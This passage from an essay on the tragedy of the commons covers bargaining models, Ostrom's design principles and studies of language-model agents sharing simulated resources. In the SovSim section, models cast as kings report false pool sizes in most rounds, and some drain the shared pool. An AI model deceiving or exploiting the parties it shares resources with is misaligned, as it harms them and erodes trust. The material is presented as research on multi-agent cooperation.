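The weaker crew drops out only when its costs reach $6 a day, which is what a day's catch sells for when the low-cost crew fishes alone. Below that, it keeps fishing and reduces the low-cost crew's profit. At a cost of $5 a day, for example, it earns only 44 cents but reduces that profit by almost $4. If four crews that each pay $3 a day join the low-cost crew, they earn $1 each, and the low-cost crew's profit falls to $16. As more of these crews arrive, its profit falls towards $9, a quarter of what it could earn alone.

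The two crews' earnings also change if one crew can commit to a number of days before the other chooses, or can keep the other out.

| Arrangement | Low-cost crew | High-cost crew | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose at once | $25.00 | $4.00 | $29.00 |
| Low-cost crew commits first | $28.13 | $0.56 | $28.69 |
| High-cost crew commits first | $20.25 | $4.50 | $24.75 |
| Low-cost crew can exclude the other | $36.00 | $0 | $36.00 |
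| High-cost crew can exclude the other | $0 | $20.25 | $20.25 |

In this model, the power to exclude matters more than efficiency. It raises the high-cost crew's profit fivefold. Similarly, the only agent with a beam in the Commons Game collected more than the eleven it kept away. Moving last is a handicap in this model because the second crew must adjust to a catch it can no longer influence. Moving last helps only a user who can take what the others have left behind.

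If exclusion costs money, the low-cost crew should pay up to $11 for it. It could also pay its rival to stay in port, and any sum between $4 and $11 would leave both better off. The exact sum depends on how well each bargains. Under open access, though, the payment would attract new crews hoping for the same offer.

### When the weak have the advantage

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that the small members of a group tend to exploit the large ones. A member who gets most of the benefit from a shared good has a reason to provide it alone, and the others can then use it without contributing.

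The stronger agent can also be the only one that shows restraint. Suppose two herders bear the damage from overgrazing in proportion to their herds, and one of them owns 80 per cent of the cattle. As in the first section, an extra animal earns its owner $100 and does $150 of damage. The large herder would bear $120 of that damage and lose $20 by adding an animal, so he holds back whatever the other does. The small herder would bear only $30 and gain $70, so he adds one. This costs the large herder $120, though he is still much richer than the small herder.

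Weaker parties can also gain ground in open conflict, a result that Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, explained by their incentives. Poorer contenders have reason to put a larger part of their resources into fighting, so they often improve their position relative to richer ones. Models of such contests commonly give side 1 the share

p₁ = F₁ᵐ / (F₁ᵐ + F₂ᵐ),

where F₁ and F₂ are the amounts the two sides spend on fighting and m measures how decisive the conflict is. If side 1 spends twice as much as side 2, it gets two thirds of the prize when m is 1 and 97 per cent when m is 5.

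For example, suppose two users have 80 and 40 units of effort. Each unit they spend on work adds one unit to a common harvest, which they divide according to the formula. When m is 1, each does best to spend 30 units on fighting, because both face the same trade-off when they spend equal amounts. That is three eighths of the richer user's effort and three quarters of the poorer user's. Together they produce 60 units and get 30 each, although one began with twice as much effort as the other.

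Hirshleifer found that the richer side gains relative to the poorer only when conflict is decisive enough. In the example, this happens when m is 5. The poorer user then puts all 40 of its units into fighting, and the richer one puts in about 48. The richer user gets 71 per cent of the harvest, which is more than the two thirds of the total effort it started with. But the harvest is only about 32 units, so the richer user ends up with 23, compared with 30 in the less decisive contest.

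Contests between AI agents could be more or less decisive. When an agent can revoke its rivals' access to a server, the contest is very decisive, and a small advantage may be enough to win everything. The contest is less decisive if agents can only send more requests than one another. A poorly funded agent can then do quite well by spending most of its budget on requests, though the agents get little useful work done.

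### Bosses and kings

In *Bosses and Kings*, Cox, Ostrom and Walker (2011) tested how unequal power affects people. Students played once, in groups of four that shared a pool of $120, and each could take up to $30 in steps of $3. A student received $1 for every $3 taken, and the four divided whatever was left in the pool equally. Taking $3 gained a student 25 cents ($1 minus a quarter of $3) and cost the group $2 in total. Each student earned $30 if nobody took anything and $10 if all took the maximum.

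In the basic game, all four chose at the same time. In a second version, a "boss" chose last, knew what the others had done and faced the same $30 limit. In a third, a "king" also chose last but could take everything that remained.

Bosses made no significant difference to how much stayed in the pool. Kings reduced it sharply, and their subjects also took more than students in the basic game. On average, each subject took about $17, and the king then took about $48 of the remaining $70. By the payoff rule, the king earned about $22 and each subject about $11. Even the king earned less than the $30 that everyone would have earned if nobody had taken anything.

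Kings also used their power differently depending on where the money came from. In a parallel set of games, each student began with $10 of his own and could contribute some of it to a fund that tripled in value. The possible payoffs were the same, but kings took an average of only 63 cents from the fund, whereas in the pool game they took $18 more than an equal $30 share. Cox and colleagues attribute the difference to reciprocity. A king sees a contribution from someone's own money as generous, but any withdrawal from a common pool leaves him with less than he started with.

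Cox, Sadiraj and Walker (2024) found in *Power asymmetry in repeated play of provision and appropriation games* that unequal power also harmed cooperation when people played repeatedly. In the theoretical model in *Power asymmetry destabilizes reciprocal cooperation in social dilemmas*, cooperation likewise declines as power becomes more unequal.

### Language models as kings

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) turns the pool game into SovSim, a simulation for language models. As in GovSim, a run lasts up to twelve rounds, and whatever remains in the pool doubles after each round, here up to $120. Four agents can therefore take $15 each per round indefinitely. The payoff rule applies in every round, and the pool collapses if less than $12 remains. The agents cannot talk to one another, and they know how many rounds are left.

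Borah used the three versions above and added a fourth, in which the king first announces the pool's size to subjects who cannot check it. The table shows the share of runs in which the pool lasted all twelve rounds, with five runs per model in each game.

| Model | Equal citizens | Boss | King | King who announces the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
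| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok-4.1 | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Equal citizens nearly always preserved the pool, though not purely out of restraint. For three of the models, the group earned exactly what four citizens would earn by taking $15 each for eleven rounds and the maximum of $30 each in the last. This is the last-round problem from the formal model, except that cooperation did not unravel in the earlier rounds.

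#### What the kings earned

Survival rates do not show whether a king profited from its power, but we can estimate this from the group's total earnings and Borah's index of how equal the payoffs were. The estimate assumes that a king's three subjects earned the same amount. The table gives approximate earnings over a whole run.

| Model | Equal citizen | King | Each of the king's subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
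| GPT-4o | $263 | $276 | $226 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | $230 | $192 | $241 |
| GPT-5 | $231 | at most $55 | at least $43 |
| Gemma-3-27B | $174 | $31 | $3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $258 | $25 | $6 |

Gemma's king earned about ten times as much as its subjects, but less than a fifth of what an equal citizen earned. Most kings in SovSim ruined themselves along with everyone else, whereas some agents in Johnson's overloaded system scored well while the group failed. GPT-5 did much better with less power. As a boss who could take no more than $30 a round, it earned about $294, and each of its workers earned about $216.

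A king has little to gain from emptying the pool early. If its subjects leave $84, the king gains $28 by taking it all, or $21 by leaving it, which also refills the pool for the next round. GPT-4o's kings usually took around $15 a round, then about $75 in the last, when restraint could no longer benefit them. They earned slightly more than citizens in groups of equals, but their groups earned about $100 less in total.

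The Gemini run resembles Olson's argument. The king, the most powerful agent, took more than an equal share of the sustainable amount in only one of the twelve rounds, while its subjects did so in every round. The king kept the pool from collapsing but ended up the poorest.

#### Why the pools collapsed

Some kings planned only one round ahead. In one run, a GPT-4o-mini king worked out its payoff for the current round correctly and took $72 of the $78 that remained, which ended the game. The same model had answered every question correctly in a separate test on choosing a sustainable amount, so it could do the arithmetic but did not apply it in the game.

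In other runs the subjects started the collapse. Subjects running o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 often reasoned that the king would take whatever they left, so they took the maximum first. This was sensible if they were right about the king, but a king who planned ahead would have had good reason to preserve the pool.

Kings that could announce the size of the pool gave a false figure in 94 per cent of rounds, usually too low. Their prompt told them that the figure did not have to be true, so this is weak evidence that they would deceive without that permission. The pool's life was not significantly shorter than under an ordinary king, but the false figures made payoffs more unequal.

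Human kings took about $48, nearly three times the average of $17.40 that GPT-4o's kings took in the first round. Borah concludes that GPT-4o's kings behaved most like human ones because the paper compares $17.40 with $18.16, which is only the amount that human kings took beyond an equal $30 share. The people also played only once, so they had no future rounds to protect.

All four agents in a SovSim run use the same model, so the experiment tests the effect of position, not intelligence. A newer model is not necessarily a better king, since GPT-5's pools collapsed and those of the older GPT-4o survived. The words "king" and "peasant" probably did not drive the results, which barely changed when Borah used neutral labels in runs with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

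### Bargaining between unequal models

Larger networks attacked more often in Gathering, but most evidence on language models of unequal ability comes from bargaining. Bargaining is relevant to shared resources because users who agree to limit their use must still negotiate how much each gives up, as the two fishing crews would have to agree on a payment between $4 and $11.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran more than 5,000 games with over 30 models in *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*. The agents divided items, negotiated treaties or chose how to spend a common budget. More capable models, as measured partly by their position in the public LMArena ranking, increased the total gain but also took more from weaker opponents. Upgrading one member's agent may therefore give a group more to share while leaving some members with less. Differences in ability disrupted the treaty negotiations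 less than the other two games, and letting models reason more did not reliably help them.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports a more complicated result. In its 9,840 negotiations, a buyer who knew the likely demand for a product and a seller who did not had to agree on a quantity and a payment. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Ability clearly affected the total gain, of which the strongest models achieved 98.9 per cent and the weakest 91 per cent. The weakest also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19 per cent of negotiations, which the strongest never did.

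A model's ability was less useful for predicting how the gain was split. When copies of one model bargained with each other, the buyer received on average 40 per cent of the gain with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's Qwen models. When the strongest Qwen model sold to other companies' models, it kept only 27 per cent. Within one company's range, the better model had an advantage. Against the same GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9 per cent and a GPT-5-mini buyer got 35.2 per cent.

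This may explain why simpler demonstrations seem to favour the stronger agent consistently. In Anthropic's Project Deal, which Liang and Xu discuss, agents traded employees' belongings, and the more capable agents sold for more and bought for less. But all the agents were Claude models, so differences between companies' models could not affect the result.

The principals' instructions mattered most of all. Liang and Xu gave each agent a discount factor, known to both sides, and these factors explained 90 per cent of the variation in the division that their experimental design produced. Bargaining theory predicts a large effect. In the economist Ariel Rubinstein's model, A and B take turns to make offers, and A, who goes first, gets a share of

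(1 − β_B) / (1 − β_A β_B),

where β_A and β_B are their discount factors. If both are 0.9, A gets 53 per cent. If B's falls to 0.8, A gets 71 per cent, because B would rather accept a poor offer than wait. A principal may therefore be able to strengthen a weak agent by telling it to act as though it can wait, although Liang and Xu found that the best setting varied with the role and the model.

Training for the task can also outweigh size. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters to haggle as a buyer. For each purchase within its budget, it received a reward of

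(B − P) / (B − C),

where B is its budget, P the price and C the seller's cost. A deal at the seller's cost scores 1, and no deal scores 0. On 128 products it had not seen in training, the model averaged 0.77, compared with 0.40 for GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning and 0.01 for the same Qwen model before training.

The untrained model tended to offer nearly all of its budget early. With $56 to spend on one product, it opened at $50 and raised its offer to $56 on its next turn, whereas the trained model opened at $10 and paid $30. During training, the trained model first made offers so low that sellers walked away, then made more moderate offers, and only later combined low offers with enough persuasion to close most deals.

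General ability may not be enough to make an agent a good negotiator. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found that models often worked out the other side's preferences early and accurately, but did not reliably use that knowledge to trade one concession for another. Opening offers had more influence on the outcome.

Against a GPT-5.4 seller, the trained buyer also did better than a GPT-5.4 buyer, averaging 0.41 compared with 0.18. But it closed only 75 per cent of the deals that could have benefited both sides, while the GPT-5.4 buyer closed 91 per cent. Liu and colleagues trained only buyers, so a seller might not gain as much from training. When users of a common-pool resource fail to agree, they usually return to overuse. If the low-cost fishing crew pushed its rival to accept $5 and succeeded three times out of four, it would earn an average of $29.50, compared with $28.50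 if it always paid $7.50. Tough bargaining would therefore benefit the stronger crew, but it would reduce the two crews' average combined earnings from $36 to $34.25.

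## Rules that keep a shared resource going

The main objection to Hardin's argument is that people who share a resource often try to change the rules they use it under, as two fishing crews do when they bargain over who stays in port. Hardin's herders never try this. Ostrom (1990), in *Reflections on the Commons*, pointed out that the suspects in the prisoner's dilemma cannot change their situation because they are in jail. Herders and fishers can meet, agree on limits and check that everyone keeps to them. Ostrom, whose work on such groups won her a Nobel prize in economics in 2009, wanted to know why some of them escape the tragedy and others don't.

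### A fishery that polices itself

One of her examples is the inshore fishery at Alanya in Turkey, which Fikret Berkes had described a few years earlier. It had about 100 fishers, many of them in boats with a crew of two or three. In the early 1970s they fought over the best spots, sometimes violently, and the competition raised their costs. Half of them belonged to the local cooperative, which began to experiment with rules and kept adjusting them for more than ten years.

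Under the rules they arrived at, the fishers draw up a list every September of all licensed fishers in Alanya and another of all usable sites, spaced so that nets at one site do not block the fish on their way to the next. The fishers then draw lots for a starting site. Each boat moves one site east every day until January, then one site west every day until May. The fish migrate in the opposite direction to the boats in each half of the season, so all the boats get an equal chance at them.

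The rotation also provides most of the monitoring. A fisher arrives early when it is his turn at a good site, so he will be there if anyone else tries to use it. The others support him because they want the same protection when they have a good site. The fishers have settled the few violations at the local coffeehouse.

Alanya's rules govern where people fish but don't limit how much they catch. They ended the fighting and the wasted effort, so the case is more like the vans at the depot than the shrinking lake. Carpenter (1998), in *Sustainability and Common-pool Resources*, gives better evidence about depletion. By the Menominee tribe's own figures, its forest in the American Midwest held about 1.2 billion board feet of timber in 1854. By the late 1990s the tribe had cut more than 2.25 billion, and 1.7 billion were still standing. Carpenter also lists mountain villages in Switzerland and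 Japan, and irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines, that have shared meadows, forests or water for hundreds of years.

### The design principles

Ostrom drew eight design principles from cases like these. *Addressing Negative Commons Governance with Positive Commons Principles* (2026) restates them for modern readers. In brief:

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
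2. The rules of use fit local conditions.
3. The people who live under the rules can help to change them.
4. Monitors, who are users or answer to them, watch both the resource and its users.
5. Penalties start small and grow with the seriousness of the offence.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. Outside authorities respect the users' right to make their own rules.
8. Large systems have several layers of organisation, with local groups inside wider ones.

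According to *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lasting institutions tend to share these eight features and failed ones tend to lack them. This pattern comes from case studies, where nobody assigned rules to villages at random, so it is hard to tell which features matter most.

### How large a penalty has to be

Monitoring and penalties work by changing the payoffs. In the first section's table, a herder gains $25 by adding an animal, whatever the other herder does. If he is fined F with probability p for doing so, restraint is the better choice when pF is more than $25. If the monitor catches one offence in four, the fine must be above $100. With ten herders on the pasture, the gain is $85, and the fine must be above $340 at the same detection rate.

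Monitors also make mistakes. If they fine offenders with probability p and innocent herders with probability q, a fine of F makes restraint the better choice only if (p − q)F is more than the gain from cheating. Suppose the fine is $100, and the monitor fines 40 per cent of offenders but also 20 per cent of innocent herders. Adding an animal then raises a herder's expected fine by only $20, so with two herders it is still profitable. This is a strong argument for monitors who know the pasture and its users well.

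A group can also expel members who cheat. In the formal model, each of the ten fishing crews earns $360 a season under their agreement, and a crew that cheats gains an extra $729 once. If the others then expel it permanently, it loses $360 in every later season, a total loss worth $6,840 at a discount factor of 0.95. The threat of expulsion deters cheating if the crews catch more than about 11 per cent of cheats.

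Expulsion is also a more credible threat than a return to overfishing, which would hurt the crews that carried it out. The nine remaining crews can share the same 60 days and earn $400 each instead of $360. But this gain gives them a reason to accuse an innocent crew, so the group needs a fair way to settle disputes.

It makes sense to start with a small penalty because monitors can make mistakes. If they wrongly accused each honest crew in 2 per cent of seasons, a group of ten honest crews that expelled members at the first accusation would lose one about every five seasons. A mistaken warning does little harm, and the threat of expulsion still deters a crew that plans to cheat repeatedly.

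### Small, stable groups

Defenders of Hardin can reply that most of these cases involve bounded groups with stable membership. Carpenter, who is sympathetic to Ostrom, concedes that successes are much harder to find at the national and global scale, or when the resource moves around. The formal model suggests that this is because strangers who may soon leave have little to lose by cheating. The fishing crews could keep their agreement only if another season was likely enough, and if each crew was likely enough to return for it.

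Ostrom's cases seem to refute the claim that users can never save a shared resource themselves, but they are weak evidence about large, changing populations. The successful groups are also not always ideal. Dietz and colleagues note that few of Hardin's critics thought all common property was efficient or fair.

### Private shares and outside authority

Many economists who built on Gordon's work recommended giving a resource a single owner, who would bear the whole loss from overuse and so have a reason to prevent it. Dividing the resource into private shares gives each owner the same reason to protect their own part.

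Private ownership requires a resource that people can divide. People can fence a pasture, but fish and air move across boundaries. It also requires laws and courts to uphold each owner's share, and owners patient enough to look after their shares. Carpenter gives the example of a forest that grows by 2 or 3 per cent a year when other investments return 10 per cent. The owner of $1 million worth of timber would earn at most $30,000 a year by cutting only the new growth, but $100,000 a year by felling everything and investing the money.

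Tokens and processor time are much easier to divide than fish, so private shares suit many of the resources that AI agents use. But fixed quotas can waste capacity if one agent has nothing to do while another has used up its share. Agents could avoid this by trading quotas.

An outside authority must know how much use the resource can bear and be able to detect and punish violations. Many of the states that took over forests and fisheries lacked the staff to enforce their rules. Ostrom thought government officials could not have written Alanya's fishing rules without posting staff there to fish for a long time.

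Self-government and outside authority can also support each other. Turkish law gave cooperatives authority over local arrangements, and Alanya's fishers leave a signed list of sites with the mayor and the local police every year. Ostrom argued that many successful institutions are mixtures of this kind, and she rejected the views that only the state or only private property can save a commons.

### Elected leaders

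*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) tested one such institution on language models by adding elections to GovSim's fishery. Most groups had eight agents, which fished for up to six rounds. The fish left after each harvest multiplied by a random factor between 1 and 3. Four of the agents were candidates with assigned characters, ranging from altruistic to competitive. Each candidate proposed a policy, the other four agents voted, and the winner's policy was added to every agent's prompt. The policy was not binding, since each agent still chose its catch in private.

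Across 640 simulations with three models, groups that held elections caught 55 per cent more fish than groups without a leader and lasted 129 per cent longer. The table shows the results for GPT-4o in groups of eight agents prompted to be honest. An equality score of 1 means all agents caught the same amount.

| Leadership | Total catch | Rounds survived | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 118 | 1.9 | 0.76 |
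| Permanent, competitive | 101 | 1.1 | 0.78 |
| Permanent, individualistic | 165 | 3.2 | 0.76 |
| Permanent, altruistic | 182 | 5.2 | 0.90 |
| Permanent, prosocial | 221 | 5.8 | 0.97 |
| Elected | 179 | 4.5 | 0.79 |

A permanent prosocial leader, whose instructions favoured the group's catch as well as its own, did better than elections on every measure. Elections beat permanent leaders on average only because the average includes competitive leaders, which emptied the lake almost at once. Voters rarely chose competitive candidates, so elections are best seen as protection against a bad leader. A company that writes its agents' prompts could appoint a good leader instead. Part of elections' advantage over leaderless groups may also come from the candidates' own restraint, because the leaderless groups had no agents with prosocial instructions.

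### Reputation, mediators and contracts

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) studies 20 GPT-4o mini agents that could rate one another. After each meeting, an agent wrote a short judgment of its partner with a score between −1 and 1, decided whether to keep the partner for later rounds, and could gossip about it to others. The table shows how often agents cooperated by the end.

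| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Voluntary energy saving | Investment game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Ratings only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

These effects are very large, but none of the three games has a stock that can run out. Agents in them could also drop partners with bad reputations, but an agent that shares a lake with an overfisher cannot protect itself that way, because the overfisher keeps taking fish.

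Reputation did much worse in *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compares several mechanisms in the same games. Six models played four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, with instructions to maximise their own points. Under repetition, the same agents met repeatedly. Under reputation, partners changed at random every round, but each agent could see its partner's recent record. Under mediation, agents could hand their decision to a program whose plan they all knew in advance. Under contracts, they could agree on payments that depended on what each of them did. The agents themselves proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts.

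In the table, a score of 0 is the payoff when everyone defects, and a score of 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows where the scores settled when simulated users kept switching to the models that earned more.

| Mechanism | Average score | After users switch models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation (partner's record) | 0.32 | Not measured |
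| Reputation (also the records of past partners) | 0.23 | Not measured |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, all of these mechanisms can support full cooperation, but universal defection also remains an equilibrium, so the differences in results come from how the models behaved. Under the reputation mechanism, the models often wrote that they were unsure of the other agents' intentions, and they cooperated less with an agent that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. More information made the results slightly worse. Ren and colleagues' agents, by contrast, wrote their own judgments and could choose their partners, and some were instructed to favour the group.

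Contracts probably did best because they change the payoffs directly. The two herders could agree that anyone who adds an animal pays the other $30. Adding one would then leave a herder $5 worse off whatever the other did, so neither would add one. As with a fine, the payment has to exceed $25 to deter them, but it goes to the herder who is harmed. Tewolde and colleagues' contracts took effect automatically, but real agents with different owners would need someone to collect the payments.

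### Norms and punishment

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, let agents punish one another in a fishery with logistic growth. An agent's wealth changed each round according to the rule

new wealth = old wealth + catch − food − γ − β,

where an agent paid γ only if it had punished someone and β only if someone had punished it. The punisher bears the whole of γ, but everyone benefits from a healthier stock, so each agent would prefer to leave punishment to others. Enforcement is therefore a public good with its own free riders. Alanya's rotation avoids this problem, because the fisher who catches a cheat is defending his own spot.

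The researchers first simulated ten simple programs that followed fixed formulas. When they switched off punishment after 15 rounds, cooperation collapsed and the stock ran down faster. They then used language models, but didn't tell the models how their actions affected their payoffs. These models could punish other agents, see how well some of the others were doing, and vote on a norm written in plain words.

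In tests with three models, groups that could neither see others' results nor vote lasted an average of 16 rounds out of a possible 50. Seeing others' results alone raised the average only to 18, while voting alone raised it to 27. Groups of agents that started with selfish beliefs lasted 38 rounds with voting alone. Imitation may do harm because the agent with the best recent results is often the one that overfishes. The benefit of voting depended on the model, and GPT-4o's groups lasted only 17 rounds with voting alone. All of these groups could use punishment, so the comparisons do not show how much it helped the language models.

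### Laws written as code

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let agents write laws as short computer programs. Five agents shared GovSim's lake for up to twelve rounds. Each needed 7 units of fish a round, or 35 for the group, and starved if its catch and savings fell short. After each harvest, the agents could propose a law, for example to cap catches, fine overfishing or expel a member. Software tested the proposal on a copy of the game and showed voters a preview of its effects. If a majority approved, the law ran automatically in every later round.

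Rehm ran eight models five times in each condition. The table shows the share of runs that lasted all twelve rounds without anyone starving. A run could count as a success even if the group had expelled members.

| Capacity of the lake | Sustainable catch at the end | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 100 | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Falls to 65 | 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Falls to 56 | 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

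Lawmaking seemed to help when there was enough fish for everyone, although the gain is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Lawmaking could not make up for a lake that was too small. At a capacity of 56, the lake can feed exactly four agents. The agents often proposed to expel named members, but voters passed only 1.6 per cent of such laws, compared with 35 per cent of catch limits. In the harshest condition, most bills that named members would have expelled at least two at once.

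In the harshest condition, giving the group a reserve of 100 units raised the success rate from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent, and nearly all the successful groups expelled no one. Extended reasoning raised the rate by the same amount, but every successful group had expelled someone. When one agent could enact laws alone, the rate was 15 per cent, but the difference from majority rule may be due to chance.

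Agents' votes also depended heavily on how the ballot presented a law. In a separate test, Rehm asked agents to vote on versions of one expulsion law. It passed 8 per cent of the time when the preview named the victim and 55 per cent when the expulsion was delayed, so the preview showed no victim. Most voters on the delayed version mentioned the expulsion in their reasons, so they had not overlooked it. People who let agents make rules should therefore test a law's effects under future conditions as well as at the moment of the vote.

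Support for expelling another agent fell by 28 percentage points when voters learned that expulsion required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning, but by only 10 when they learned that the expelled agent would die. Something like Ostrom's graduated penalties thus influenced the models' votes once the prompt included them. But these laws expelled agents to save fish rather than to punish cheating, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well the threat of expulsion deters overuse.

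### Which of Ostrom's conditions AI agents meet

Monitoring is the easiest condition for AI agents to meet. A server can log every request, so a fine slightly larger than the gain from cheating would be enough to deter it. Code can also cap an agent's use, which makes exceeding the limit impossible. Agents can help make the rules too, as Rehm's did, although an operator can overwrite whatever its agents decide.

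*Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for knowledge bases that many agents edit, proposes penalties that escalate from warnings to rate limits, then suspensions and finally bans. But an agent that keeps no memory between sessions cannot learn from a penalty. The penalty then only contains the damage, unless it also reaches an operator who cares about it.

Clear boundaries are even harder to set, because agents are easy to copy. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* points out that a group must define both the shared resource and its members. Suppose ten users agree that every agent gets an equal quota and one vote. If nine of them run one agent each and the tenth runs ten copies, the tenth gets 10 of the 19 quotas, or 53 per cent of the resource, and a majority in any vote. Quotas and votes should therefore belong to principals rather than agents.

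Penalties and reputation work less well when agents can switch to new identities. An agent that gains $25 from each violation and can open a new account for $5 will never pay a fine of more than $5, because it can abandon the old account, so fines will not deter it even if every violation is caught. A $100 deposit that the agent forfeits if caught would work as long as the group catches more than one violation in four. *Deliberative Curation* instead limits the influence of newcomers, which makes a new identity less valuable but also holds back honest newcomers.

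An operator can also replace the model behind an agent and keep the name, so a good record may belong to a system that is no longer running. But copying can sometimes make reputation more informative. If fifty agents run the same model with the same instructions, one agent's record is evidence about the other forty-nine.

Telling agents that they trust one another does not reliably replace a record. Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, added statements about the agents' relations to GovSim's prompts. Groups with friendly relations usually sustained the lake better than groups with hostile ones, but whether the friendly groups also did better than groups with no such statement depended on the model.

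Designers therefore have to build stable membership for AI agents, whereas a village largely has it already. A company can give each of its agents a permanent identity tied to a budget. On a public network, the agents' owners would first have to agree on who issues identities and how to stop one owner from collecting many.
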